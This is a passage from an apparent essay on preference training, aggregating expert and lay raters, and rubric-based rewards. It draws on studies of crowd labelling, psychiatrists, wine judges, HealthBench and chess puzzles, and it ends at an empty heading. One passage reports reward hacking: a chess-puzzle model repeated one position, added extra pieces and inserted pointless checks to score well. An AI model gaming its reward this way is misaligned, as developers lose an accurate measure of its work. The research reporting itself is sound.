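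No known test from 2025 or 2026 had experts blindly compare a model's work from before and after preference training, though one may exist. The closest is in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), where three human judges compared a small model's answers from before and after reinforcement learning without knowing which were which. The judges were non-experts recruited internally, and the paper presents the comparison as a small check on its automatic scores. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) compared models from before and after such training as judges of other people's work. In one comparison, the earlier version couldn't reliably tell real texts from scrambled words, so the study draws no conclusion about what the training had changed. It is therefore still unknown how often preference training removes an expert value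 from a model's work, and how much it removes.

### Human experts under lay oversight

There is more evidence about human experts who have to satisfy people without their expertise. Nguyen describes three effects this oversight can have, which he calls deception, limitation and guidance. In deception, experts act on their real reasons but invent others for the public. A doctor may treat a patient on trained instinct, then write down a reason that fits the official criteria. In limitation, experts take only actions they can justify publicly, but still use their own judgement to choose among them. In guidance, they use the public criteria to decide what to do.

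His main example is the National Endowment for the Arts, a US public funding body. Members of Congress accused it of mishandling money because the plays it supported sold too few tickets. Under limitation, the endowment would consider only plays likely to sell reasonably well and fund the best of those. Under guidance, it would choose plays for their ticket sales.

People can let a metric guide them partly or completely. A professor whose promotion depends on citations can still give some up to study an unpopular topic that she loves. If citations become her main goal, she has nothing left to weigh against them. Nguyen cites research finding that administrators at American law schools at first balanced published rankings against other commitments, but within a decade had mostly adopted the rankings as their primary goal.

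The doctor's deception is a poor analogy for preference training. The false paperwork protects good treatment because the overseer sees the stated reason and the patient still gets the right drug. A reward model scores the answer itself, so training changes the answer. The invented evidence in Wen's experiment may look similar to the paperwork, but it supported wrong answers, while the paperwork covers for a sound decision.

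Guidance is much closer, because the reward is a target and training pushes the policy toward it as far as it can. The drift penalty even works somewhat like the professor's love of her topic, since it preserves part of what the model did before. But the similarity is only in the outcome. Nguyen thinks people adopt simple measures partly because clear goals are a relief from subtle ones, whereas a training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely whatever they contain. An administrator can also notice the change and object to it, but in the GPT-4o case the objection had to come from testers outside the model.

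Nguyen also distinguishes overseers who lack expertise from those who lack only time, such as a scientist who becomes a chief executive. Wen's readers seem closer to the second group. Most said they were teachers, writers, editors or students, and the correct answers came from people who had read the same passages without a time limit. The mistakes Wen's readers made are therefore better evidence about hurried judgement than about merits that take years of practice to see.

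Limitation doesn't describe ordinary preference training, but a developer could imitate it by capping the reward for polish. Suppose the reward stops increasing with $s$ above 0.8. With $b = 0.09$, the best policy stops at $s = 0.8$ and uses the rest of its budget on the double meaning, which brings $v$ to 0.6 instead of 0.09. A faint preference is then enough, because extra polish earns no more reward. With the same cap but $b = -0.29$, the policy uses the rest of its budget to damage the double meaning, and $v$ falls to −0.6 instead of −0.28. Before using a cap, the developer would need enough expert judgements to know whether the faint preference favours or opposes the double meaning.

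## Finding the experts inside pooled data

A developer who needs expert judgements can hire experts, but a large pool of raters probably includes a few already. Identifying them from their votes alone would get more use out of comparisons the developer has already paid for. Most methods for doing this need a record of which votes came from the same person, though not who that person is. *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) points out that public datasets of diverse human preferences typically omit rater identifiers.

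### Estimating the answers and the raters together

If a company knew which translation in each pair was better, it could mark each rater's votes like an exam. If it knew how accurate each rater was, it could weight the votes and work out which translation was better. It starts with neither. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a procedure that alternates between the two calculations. For comparisons, a simple version runs as follows:

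1. On each pair, take the majority's choice as the provisional answer.
2. Estimate each rater's accuracy as the share of pairs on which that rater agrees with the provisional answers.
3. Work out the answers again, this time multiplying together the odds that each rater is right. A rater with an estimated accuracy of 80% has odds of 4 to 1. A rater at 50% has even odds, which change nothing.
4. Return to step 2, and stop when the answers no longer change.

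The full procedure assigns each possible answer a probability instead of choosing one, and it estimates a separate rate for each kind of mistake a rater can make.

Suppose two translators and three careless readers compare many pairs of translations for faithfulness. Each translator is right 95% of the time, and the readers click at random. Graded against the majority, the translators score 84% and the readers 64%. The readers score above 50% because each reader's own vote counts toward the majority. These scores imply odds of being right of about 5.2 to 1 for each translator and 1.75 to 1 for each reader. When both translators vote one way and all three readers vote the other, the readers win a simple majority vote, but multiplying the odds on each side favors the translators by 27 to 5.4. Grading everyone against the corrected results gives accuracy estimates close to the truth, even though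 nobody told the company who the translators were.

Suppose the pool has one such translator and four readers. Each reader picks the easier translation 90% of the time, and the easier translation is the more faithful one in 30% of pairs.

| Pool | Pass | Translators' estimated accuracy | Readers' estimated accuracy | Answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two translators, three random clickers | First | 84% | 64% | 84% |
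| | Second | 95% | 52% | 95% |
| One translator, four readers who follow ease | First | 35% | 90% | 33% |
| | Second | 31% | 90% | 29% |

The readers agree with one another because they all follow ease of reading, so they appear highly accurate, while the translator appears to be right less than half the time, which is worse than guessing. Her vote for one translation therefore counts slightly in favour of the other. The final answers are right on 29% of pairs, whereas the translator's answers alone would have been right on 95%. Dawid and Skene's model assumes that each pair has one hidden answer and that raters' mistakes are unrelated once that answer is fixed. The four readers fit these assumptions perfectly if the hidden answer is which translation is easier to read.

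*REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar collapse with simulated raters. Three raters answered every question in five multiple-choice datasets. One was right 90% of the time and the other two were right 10% of the time. The researchers trained a language model on the answers that Dawid and Skene's procedure recovered. On all five datasets, it did worse than a model trained on majority votes, and on one set of four-option questions it scored 19%, compared with 43% for the majority-vote model. They attribute this to the unreliable majority pulling the procedure towards the wrong consensus.

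The procedure did much better with real crowd workers. In one test, workers had marked whether Wikipedia comments were personal attacks. The pool combined the 150 workers who agreed most with the dataset's reference labels and the 150 who agreed least. A model trained on the procedure's answers reached 92% accuracy, compared with 85% for one trained on majority votes. Most people can recognise a personal attack, so the weaker workers' mistakes probably came more from carelessness than from a shared blind spot. The test also defined reliability as agreement with the reference labels, which is quite different from long practice in a field.

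### Letting the model help to grade the raters

Dawid and Skene's procedure needs several votes on each item, but companies often buy only one. REALM gets round this by training the language model and the estimates of reliability together, so that what the model learns from one item helps to grade the rater of another. It assumes that rater $i$ gives label $y$ with probability

$$P(y) = \beta_i\,P_{\text{model}}(y) + \frac{1-\beta_i}{K}$$

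Here $K$ is the number of options and $\beta_i$ is the rater's expertise. A rater with $\beta_i = 1$ answers as the model predicts, and one with $\beta_i = 0$ guesses. During training, $\beta_i$ falls for raters whose labels don't fit what the model is learning, so their labels affect the model less.

With one real crowd label per Wikipedia comment, REALM reached 92% accuracy, against 85% for training that ignored who gave each label. It also estimated each rater's expertise separately for each task. In a simulation with three tasks and three raters, each reliable on a different task, the largest model scored 61% with REALM and 55% without it. With correct labels throughout, it would have scored 65%. On comments labelled by trained raters of similar quality, REALM made almost no difference, as expected when there are no weak raters to discount.

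REALM also succeeded on a dataset where most of the labels were wrong. The dataset asks two-option questions about everyday physics, such as how to do a household task. The two poor simulated raters were right 10% of the time. Ghiasvand and colleagues call this near-random, but guessing between two options would be right half the time, so these raters were reliably wrong. The largest model reached 26% accuracy with ordinary training on one label per question and 76% with REALM, even though two thirds of the labels came from raters who were usually wrong in the same direction. The labels fit the wrong answers better, so something else must have favoured the right ones. The most likely source is the language model's earlier training, which would have made the reliable rater's answers easier to learn.

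If so, REALM's outside source of information is whatever the model already knows. That could help with an unsafe dose, which medical texts discuss at length, and it might help with poetry if the original training text contained enough good criticism. It helps little once enough of the labels are wrong. When Ghiasvand's team used a smaller model and went from one reliable rater in three to one in ten, accuracy on the physics questions fell from 65% to 44%, below chance. They attribute this to expertise being hard to tell from guesswork when there are only two options. Preference comparisons usually have two options as well, but REALM has so far been a method for fixed labels, and the team did not test it on preferences.

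### The lone expert and the careless rater

The translator in the second pool scored 31%, which at least stands out. If the easier translation were instead the more faithful one in half of all pairs, the simple version of Dawid and Skene's procedure would estimate her accuracy at 52%, the same as for the random clickers in the first pool. A company that removed raters with scores near 50% would remove her along with them.

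An inexpensive way to tell the translator from someone clicking at random is to show each rater some of the same pairs again a few weeks later. *PrefMoE* notes that one person may label the same pair differently at different times. If the translator's rare mistakes are independent, she will repeat her choice about 90% of the time, while the random clicker will repeat it half the time. But a consistent rater may still have a poor standard, since a reader who always picks the shorter translation will repeat every choice.

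If the pool contains several experts, the company can also look for groups who disagree with everyone else in the same way. Chhan and colleagues weight raters by the main pattern in how their votes vary together. Their method assumes that at least 51% of raters share the true standard and that raters' errors are independent. In simulated crowds of 7 to 15 people, the weighted vote was more accurate than a simple majority about 90% of the time, usually by up to four percentage points. They then simulated 150 people watching a one-legged robot, of whom 110 preferred it to move forward quickly and 40 preferred it to jump high. The weights separated the two groups fairly cleanly without any information about who wanted what, and about 1% of the votes recovered for the jumping group were wrong.

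The same calculation might find five translators among a hundred readers if everyone judged every pair. But the people who wanted the robot to jump had no special expertise, only a different goal. Five readers who share a dislike of rhyme could form as clear a group as five translators. Finding the groups also depends on the outputs being compared. After more training, the robot moved forward fast on the same attempts in which it jumped high, so the two groups' votes agreed and the method could no longer separate them.

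To find out which group judges merit correctly, the company needs some pairs whose answers it has decided in advance. On twenty such pairs, a translator who is right 95% of the time would almost certainly get at least 15 right, while a random clicker would do so about 2% of the time. With 95 clickers in the pool, about two would still pass by luck, so a second test would be worthwhile. In many of the pairs, the easier translation should be the less faithful one, because otherwise a reader who picks whichever is easier to read could pass too. The company still needs experts, because someone outside the pool has to decide the answers correctly.

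### Weighting raters inside a reward model

*The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) models differences in expertise in preference learning for simulated control tasks. It multiplies the score gap in the usual formula by a number $\beta$ that depends on both the teacher (the paper's word for a rater) and the pair being compared. With a gap of 2, a teacher picks the better option 88% of the time if $\beta = 1$ and 55% of the time if $\beta = 0.1$.

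One experiment used four artificial teachers with different specialities to compare two ways of assigning questions. Choosing teachers at random gave a simulated walking robot an average final score of 259, while always choosing the most expert teacher for the question gave 890. When the task was balancing a pole on a cart, the score rose from 396 to 756, though individual runs varied widely. Some questions, such as a comparison between two very different movements, fell outside every teacher's speciality. Asking for comparisons between more similar movements raised the walking score a little further, but it lowered the balancing score unless combined with another way of choosing questions.

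These results show how much a developer could gain from knowing who is expert in what. The experimenters supplied that knowledge, and they say that always picking the best teacher would not be feasible with real people. Their teachers also shared one standard and differed only in how reliably they applied it. The model would not fit a lay reader who votes for rhyme because she wants rhyme, however carefully anyone measured her reliability.

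Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, estimate the reliability instead of assuming it. They give each rater a single trust value, $\alpha$, and fit it at the same time as the reward model:

$$P(\text{rater picks } B) = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(r_B - r_A)\big)$$

The method counts a rater's choices as usual if their trust value is positive and ignores them if it is near zero. If the value is negative, the method reverses the choices, so a rater who is consistently wrong becomes nearly as useful as one who is consistently right. In one simulated robot-arm task with three reliable raters and one who always favoured the worse behaviour, this method succeeded about 85% of the time, while the same training system without trust values almost never succeeded.

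Reversing every score and every trust value leaves all the predicted votes unchanged, so the votes fit both versions equally well. Hosseini's team resolves this by starting the reward model with no preference between any two outputs and equal trust in every rater. The first step of training is then close to ordinary pooling, and later steps raise trust in the raters who agree with the direction set by the first. In tests with simulated raters, the method found the right direction in all 200 runs with three reliable raters and one adversarial rater, and in none of the 200 runs with one reliable rater and three adversarial ones. In mixtures of ten simulated raters, it succeeded about 99% of the time when reliable raters outnumbered adversarial ones and failed when they didn't.

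Lay readers of the poem could cause the same failure without meaning to sabotage anyone. Suppose that on every pair 95% of translators and 40% of lay readers choose the translation with the double meaning. The votes fit perfectly if that translation is ahead by 2.94, with a trust of 1 for translators and −0.14 for lay readers. They fit just as well with the signs reversed, so that the translation is behind by 2.94, with a trust of −1 for translators and 0.14 for lay readers. Because translators are only 5% of the pool, the pooled vote leans against the double meaning, and training will tend towards the second solution. Ordinary pooling put the translation with the double meaning behind by only 0.29. The second solution would make that error ten times as large, because it treats translators as the most informative people in the pool but reverses their votes.

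The company could choose between the two solutions if it knew that one rater was reliable, or if it had a small set of pairs with settled answers. Hosseini and colleagues mention such external anchors as future work. Without one, their method depends on reliable raters outnumbering those who tend to give the opposite answer.

### Answers that are more popular than people expect

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a method in which each person answers a question and predicts how others will answer it. The method selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted, even if only a minority gave it. It needs no record of anyone's earlier votes, so it can work on a single question.

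The podcast Data Skeptic explains the rule with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say "yes" because Philadelphia is a large, famous city. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say "no", and they can easily imagine others making the mistake. People who make the mistake have no reason to expect many others to say "no". Almost everyone therefore predicts a large majority for "yes", and more people say "no" than predicted.

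According to MIT News, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than simple majority voting in tests covering state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' diagnoses and art auction prices. It also beat votes weighted by confidence. Prelec and colleagues suggest using it for panel decisions about artistic merit, but these tests used questions with checkable answers. Auction prices measure what buyers pay, which can be little even for a good painting.

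Suppose 20% of a new group of readers can see the double meaning in translation B, and they alone choose B. They expect 25% of the group to choose B, while the other 80% expect 10%. The average prediction is 0.2 × 25% + 0.8 × 10%, or 13%. The actual share, 20%, is higher than predicted, so B is surprisingly popular and the rule selects it.

Now suppose that the other readers know that critics often admire awkward, unrhymed translations. They still prefer A, but they expect 30% of the group to choose B. The average prediction for B rises to 29%, which is more than B's actual share of the vote, so the rule selects A even though nobody's vote or ability to judge the poems has changed. With these numbers, the rule fails whenever the other readers expect more than 18.75% of the group to choose B.

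The rule therefore works best for values that depend on facts. A parent who doesn't know the safe dose for a child probably doesn't expect many other people to reject the warmer answer because of the dose. But lay people often know that experts in wine, poetry or modern art have unusual tastes, even when they can't perceive, or don't care about, what the experts perceive. Their predictions therefore already allow for the experts' votes.

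A minority's choice can also get more votes than people predicted for reasons unrelated to merit. If the first letters of A's lines spelled the name of a football club, the club's fans might vote for A while everyone else failed to notice. Other people wouldn't predict the fans' votes, so the rule could select A. The rule relies on the unpredicted votes coming from the better-informed group, and the votes and predictions on a single pair can't show whether they do.

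Companies would also have to collect preferences differently. The rule requires many people to judge the same pair and predict one another's choices, while a company training a reward model usually wants a few judgements on each of many thousands of pairs. It might be more practical for the company to use the rule to settle answers for a small set of test pairs, then grade its raters against those answers. That would work only for pairs where the company had reason to think lay readers didn't already know what experts tend to choose.

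## What experts can supply when they are asked directly

Most ways of finding experts in a pool of raters need some comparisons that a competent person has already settled. A company could skip the search and pay experts from the start. The experts can label outputs, as other raters do, or write down their criteria for a model to apply. Labels are most useful if experts agree reasonably well with one another and each expert judges the same output similarly on different occasions. To write criteria, experts must be able to say what they look for.

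### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to score 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 messages, on subjects from suicidal thoughts to ADHD. The psychiatrists practised together with the scoring guide for 90 minutes. Each then scored every reply alone, rating eight qualities on five-point scales without knowing which model had written it.

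The main measure of agreement was the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the replies rather than from differences between raters or noise. Researchers commonly call anything below 0.40 poor. The psychiatrists' correlations ranged from 0.087 for boundaries (how clearly a reply stated an AI's limits) to 0.295 for active listening.

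Jafari and colleagues report that psychiatrists disagreed most about replies on suicide and self-harm. On average, a psychiatrist's score was 0.598 points from the group's mean for replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD. But the distance was marginally greater, at 0.602, for replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations. The experts therefore disagreed most where a bad reply could do the most damage, although the differences between categories were modest.

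In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different outlooks. Psychiatrist A first considered whether a reply could hurt someone, and passed most replies that couldn't. B cared most about whether the person would seek help, and counted a safe but cold reply as a failure if it made them close the chat. C stressed culture and circumstances. Because an AI can't know a user's situation, C wanted it to say outright that it was an AI and not a professional, while A thought it was enough for a reply to avoid posing as therapy and to suggest professional help. On boundaries, A's scores averaged 3.8 and C's averaged 2.1.

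The interviews are good evidence that A and C held different standards, but the difference would matter less in preference comparisons than the low correlations suggest. If C had scored every reply one point below A, the correlation would have fallen, yet the two would have picked the same winner in every pair. C actually gave 92% of replies a 2 for boundaries, so C would mostly have called ties on that quality. Jafari and colleagues note that when A gave a 4, C gave a 2 in 96% of cases, but that is only slightly above C's usual rate and doesn't show that C was reacting against what A liked.

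The evidence that C's outlook was consistent also has problems. The study reports that C found the replies more harmful than the other psychiatrists did, citing C's harm scores, which were the highest. But it also says that 5 was the best score on every scale, which would mean C found the replies the least harmful. Each psychiatrist scored each reply only once, so nobody knows how often C would have given the same score a second time.

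### Whether experts agree with themselves

Wine competitions can test whether expert judges are consistent, because organisers can serve them the same wine more than once. In *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, Hodgson (2008) analysed four years of such tests, with 65 to 70 judges a year. Each panel of four judges tasted a flight of 30 wines that included three samples from the same bottle. About 10% of judges scored the identical samples within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine scores ranging from bronze to gold.

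In Hume's story, Sancho Panza's kinsmen correctly detected leather and iron in a cask of wine, but they tasted it only once, so the story doesn't show whether their judgments were consistent. A judge who gives the same bottle a bronze one time and a gold another can't be reporting a fine distinction both times. *How Expert are “Expert” Wine Judges?* (Hodgson, 2009) proposes a weighted kappa of 0.7 between a judge's repeated scores as the standard for an expert. In each of two studies, fewer than 30% of the judges would have met it.

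Medals from different competitions also agree poorly. Goode (2009), in *Are wine competitions reliable?*, quotes an analysis of 2,440 wines that each entered more than three US competitions. Of these, 47% won a gold medal somewhere, and 84% of those won nothing in another competition. Luck alone could produce many such medals. If every wine had a 15% chance of gold at each competition, 48% of wines would win at least one gold in four attempts.

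These results cast doubt on wine medals, but they don't show that there are no real differences to taste. Hodgson found judges more consistent about wines they disliked than wines they liked, so they may detect faults more reliably than they rank merits. Having to taste thirty wines in a flight may also have made them less consistent. A company that wanted reliable judges could hire the consistent 10%, after a second test to exclude those who were consistent by luck.

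Blind tastings by people with and without wine training test whether training changes what people respond to. Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues (2008), in *Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?*, analysed more than 6,000 tastings by people who didn't know the price. More than 500 people took part, and the wines cost from $1.65 to $150, according to *Do expensive wines taste better?* (2008), a note on the wine writer Jancis Robinson's site. Overall, people liked expensive wines slightly less. For people with wine training, the published abstract reports "indications of a non-negative relationship" between price and enjoyment. An earlier working paper by Goldstein and colleagues called the relationship positive.

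A non-negative relationship could be no relationship at all, so this is weak evidence that trained palates detect quality. Price is also a poor measure of quality, because scarcity and reputation raise it too. Even a clear positive relationship wouldn't show whether training had taught people to detect quality or to like an expensive style.

### Three readings of expert disagreement

When experts disagree, at least one of them may be wrong about a question that has a right answer. They may instead be applying different but defensible standards, as A and C seem to have done on boundaries. Or the field may have no shared standard of merit, in which case their verdicts reflect personal liking, habit or mood. A company that averages their scores gets something different in each case.

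| Reading | The same expert, asked again | Averages from two large panels | What averaging produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Often changes the answer | Nearly the same | An estimate of the right answer, if the mistakes don't lean one way |
| Plural standards | Usually repeats the answer and the reason | Similar, if both panels have the same mix of outlooks | A compromise that may match nobody's standard |
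| No shared standard | May or may not repeat the answer | Unrelated | A number that says nothing about merit |

A standard formula predicts how closely the averages of two panels would agree. If $R$ is the intraclass correlation for one expert, the reliability of an average over $k$ experts is

$$R_k = \frac{kR}{1+(k-1)R}$$

The psychiatrists' $R$ across all eight qualities was 0.269. For three psychiatrists the formula gives 0.525, the figure Jafari and colleagues report. Reaching 0.9 would take about 25 psychiatrists, or about 95 for boundaries alone. If $R$ were zero, adding experts would not raise the result.

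So the psychiatrists' scores, though poor, have something in common. That counts against the view that they share no standard, although a shared fashion would also make panels agree. The formula can't distinguish disagreement caused by error from disagreement caused by different standards. The average of 25 psychiatrists' scores would be stable in either case, but if their standards differ, it would be a compromise between people like A and people like C.

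Retesting would better distinguish error from a different standard. Judges who give the same bottle different medals are making errors, or at least have no settled view. If C marked down the same replies three months later for the same reason, that would be strong evidence of a different standard. An even better test would use new replies that differ only in whether they include the reminder C wants. If the standards differ, C should prefer the version with the reminder, and A should be indifferent or prefer the other. The psychiatrists gave their explanations after scoring, so they could have been justifying decisions they had made on other grounds. Predictions about new replies would guard against that.

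Missing information can also look like a difference in standards. Psychiatrist B told the interviewers that two raters may imagine different patients. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found signs of this among doctors judging medical answers. Doctors split on 28.0% of cases where the question was vague or left out context that someone could have supplied, compared with 13.4% of cases where the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty. Telling raters more about the patient might therefore remove some disagreement without anyone changing their clinical outlook. The effect is limited, since these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in whether doctors disagreed.

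Averaging isn't always a mistake, even when experts really do have different standards. Suppose psychiatrist A scores a reply with a blunt reminder 1, one with a brief reminder 4 and one with no reminder 5, while psychiatrist C scores them 5, 4 and 1. The brief reminder has the highest average, 4 against 3 for each of the others, and both psychiatrists find it nearly as good as their favourite. Now suppose both think the brief reminder fails at either purpose and give it a 2. The other two replies tie at 3, and the averages no longer show that A prefers no reminder and C prefers a blunt one. Keeping each expert's scores separate would preserve that difference. Jafari and colleagues also suggest asking experts to state their outlook before they start, so that developers can see which outlook produced each score.

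### Turning criteria into a reward

A written criterion can carry an expert's knowledge into thousands of judgements that the expert never makes. HealthBench, a test of medical answers that OpenAI released in 2025, works this way. Doctors wrote criteria for what a good answer should or shouldn't contain, each worth between −10 and +10 points, and a language model, GPT-4.1, checks which ones an answer meets. A developer can use the same kind of score for training. If $m_i$ is 1 when the answer meets criterion $i$ and 0 when it doesn't, and $w_i$ is the number of points, a simple reward is

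$$r = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, m_i}{\sum_{w_i>0} w_i}$$

The denominator is the most points an answer could earn. Reinforcement learning can then use this reward in place of one fitted to votes.

For the parent of the feverish child, a doctor might give 8 points for the correct dose, 5 for saying when to seek urgent help, 3 for a warm tone and −10 for a dose above the safe limit. A warm answer that says when to seek urgent help but gives an unsafe dose earns 5 + 3 − 10, or −2 out of a possible 16, which is a reward of about −0.13. A cold answer with the correct dose and the same warning earns 13 out of 16, or 0.81. These scores stay the same however many lay readers prefer the warm answer, because they come from the doctor's points and not from votes. A policy can also earn all 16 points, since an answer can be warm and still give the correct dose.

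The approach works especially well for values that depend on facts. The doctor has to know the dose limit to write the criterion, but the model that applies the criterion only has to identify the dose in the answer. But medical training doesn't settle how many points warmth should be worth.

Applying criteria still takes judgement. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 yes-or-no verdicts by 186 doctors on whether answers met 34 of HealthBench's criteria. Doctors judging the same answer against the same criterion disagreed in 22.5% of cases. GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with one another, so a developer who used it as the grader would get verdicts roughly as reliable as a single doctor's.

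Differences between doctors accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so personal strictness mattered much less than it seems to have among the three psychiatrists, perhaps because a yes-or-no question about one criterion leaves less room for it. Doctors disagreed slightly more on criteria with evaluative wording, but the wording explained only about 1% of the disagreement. Most of the variation, 81.8%, came from how particular doctors judged particular cases. Some of that may be individual doctors being inconsistent. No doctor in the data judged a case twice, but Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined borderline breast biopsies repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

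Developers can also convert criteria into preference comparisons. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) started with 100 expert-written questions on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. Four language models answered each question from ten supplied passages, which didn't always include the one with the answer. Another language model then labelled the answers. Declining to answer ranked above attempting an answer when the passages didn't contain it, and below when they did. Between two attempts, the one more faithful to the passages won, with ties broken by correctness and then completeness.

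Under this ordering, an incorrect answer can't compensate by being more complete. A weighted sum would allow that if the points were badly chosen. After dropping ties, the method produced 1,220 comparisons from 3,600 possible pairs. Training on a mix of such comparisons, general ones, and extra examples that balanced the lengths of good and bad answers raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by up to 25.6 percentage points.

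No lawyer made these comparisons, and the same language model labelled both the training and the test pairs, so some of the gain could be closer agreement with that model. When Franzone and colleagues rebuilt the comparisons from other models' labels, 91.7% kept the same winner and 1.2% reversed. The trained models also improved on separate tests of US law, including by 16.2 points on one about housing statutes. The criteria seem to have captured something real about using sources carefully, though they were criteria that are easy to state.

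### Criteria that experts can't fully state

Experts may be unable to state everything they use to make a judgment. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine experts, three from language-technology research and six from the IT industry, who had scored business proposals that AI systems wrote from patents. The researchers later gave them a questionnaire about their background, their criteria for each quality and their reasons for some of their scores. The team then tried to make a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, reproduce each expert's scores.

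The team used model editing, which changes selected parameters to insert new information. One version used the expert's background, such as their profession and years of experience, and matched the expert's exact score about 29% of the time on average. Adding the expert's stated criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts, by up to 13 percentage points, left it unchanged for one and raised it for one. When the team also added the experts' reasons, accuracy was again below the background-only version for seven of the nine. A separate method that trained the model on a few of each expert's actual scores averaged about 33%, with large gains for some experts and small losses for others.

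Lin and colleagues suggest that the experts relied partly on tacit knowledge. The best-known statement of the idea comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966): "we can know more than we can tell." He observes that people can pick out a familiar face among thousands but usually can't say how. An expert may likewise recognise a strong proposal through many small cues that never appear in the written criteria. Those criteria may then mislead a model because they include only a few of the cues but look like the whole standard. McDowell's doubts about rules would lead us to expect the same.

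Tacit knowledge is only one explanation for Lin's result. The experts described their criteria after scoring the proposals, so they may have described standards they adopted later or reasons they made up. When they scored some proposals again about three months later, only 37.5% of scores were unchanged, though none moved by more than a point. The reported percentages are consistent with as few as eight repeated scores. Longer text about criteria may also have made the edits worse, because model editing was developed mainly for inserting facts. A stronger model that read the criteria in its prompt might have used them better.

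Some of the errors don't look like the effect of tacit knowledge. Averaged over the edited versions, accuracy was 36% for technical validity and 33% for specificity, but 4% for innovativeness. Random guessing on a ten-point scale would be right 10% of the time. A model that does worse is probably scoring consistently too high or too low, which a developer could correct without learning how experts recognise innovation.

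Polanyi's discussion of faces also explains why comparisons might succeed where written criteria fail. He notes that police kept collections of pictures of noses, mouths and other features, and that a witness who couldn't describe a face could build a good likeness by choosing among them. The witness still couldn't say how they matched the pictures to the face they remembered. Similarly, a translator may be able to choose the better of two versions of a line without being able to say how they judged it.

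A developer could use both methods and measure what the criteria leave out. Translators would first write the best criteria they could, including the double meanings each poem ought to keep. The developer would then find pairs of translations that score the same on those criteria and ask each translator separately which is better. If the translators agreed much more often than chance, they would be responding to something the criteria had missed, and their choices could train a reward model to cover it. If they agreed no more often than chance, the criteria might be complete, or the translators might have different standards for qualities the criteria don't cover. Asking each translator to judge the same pairs again later would help to show which.

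### A formal reward for beautiful chess

An expert standard for chess puzzles is relatively easy to write down, even if players describe it as beauty. In *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*, Feng, Veeriah and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind trained a model on puzzles from the chess site Lichess, then improved it with reinforcement learning. The reward was 1 for a position with a single winning line and a surprising solution, 0 for any other legal position and −2 for an illegal one.

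Chess writers often associate creativity with moves that look terrible but turn out to be brilliant. To measure this, the team compared a chess program's results after a brief search with its results after a long one. A move that the program finds only after a deep search is likely to surprise a person. The team chose the measure's weights using 84 hand-picked positions (39 good examples of surprise and 45 poor ones), many from books on creative chess. On 41 further examples, the measure ranked the good ones above the poor ones with an average precision of 0.74, while a random order would score a little over 0.5. The measure therefore came partly from stated criteria and partly from examples of what players find surprising.

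The model soon learned to score well without making good puzzles. It repeated one successful position, added extra queens and knights, and produced positions where pointless checks made the program's search harder. In response, the team rewarded only positions that differed from earlier ones, limited the number of pieces and penalised drift from the original model. After training, 2.5% of the model's positions met the test for both uniqueness and surprise, up from 0.22%.

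Eight strong players then rated ten puzzles from each of four sources, in random order, from 0 to 3.

| Source | Creativity | Fun | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lichess puzzles | 1.70 | 1.49 | 1.70 |
| AI puzzles chosen by the reward | 2.10 | 1.96 | 1.98 |
| Puzzles from chess books | 2.39 | 2.22 | 2.05 |
| AI puzzles screened by experienced players | 2.48 | 2.56 | 2.12 |

All the puzzles in the study, including those from Lichess, had passed the formal test, so the test alone didn't separate the best from the good. The AI-generated puzzles that the reward ranked highest scored above the Lichess puzzles but below those from books. Only the puzzles that experienced players had picked from the top-ranked candidates scored above the book puzzles, and their lead in creativity was well within the spread of the ratings. The reward was good at cutting millions of positions down to a few hundred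 worth reviewing, but people still had to make the final choice.

*Evaluating In Silico Creativity* (Veeriah, Barbero and colleagues, 2025) reports what three well-known experts thought of the screened collection. All three admired a puzzle in which White leaves both rooks to be captured so that a badly placed queen can join the attack, but otherwise they rarely chose the same favourites. They found some positions trivial or unrealistic, and Jonathan Levitt, a grandmaster, thought the endgame compositions weren't yet good enough to win prizes. Levitt and Amatzia Avni, another of the three, had written books that supplied examples for the reward. Their praise is therefore good evidence that the system met a standard they had helped to define, but weaker evidence that players with other tastes would agree.

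Companies might reduce the experts' work further by using language models to apply their criteria. In *Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), language models were calibrated on a small set of expert ratings and then scored puzzles against criteria that experts had designed. Puzzles recommended by the paper's new system scored 70.3 out of 100 for fun, compared with 65.6 for those Chess.com had actually served. The two sets scored the same for how informative they were. The paper calls these results preliminary because people didn't make the ratings.

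In chess, unlike in most arts, a program can prove, or nearly prove, that a sacrifice works, and the depth of its search roughly measures how hard the idea is to see. Part of what makes a chess move beautiful can therefore be checked, whereas a reward for translation would have to rely much more on the translators' own choices.

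## Learning from the records a practice leaves behind

Experts make many judgements that no AI company asked for. An editor accepts one submission and rejects another, and a physicist builds on one of a dozen papers published that week. A practice record is the evidence of these judgements left by a field's ordinary work, such as citations, acceptances or a canon of admired books. A developer who could train on such a record wouldn't have to identify the experts in a pool of raters or pay them to compare outputs, and would have far more judgements than any panel could supply.

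### Turning citations into comparisons

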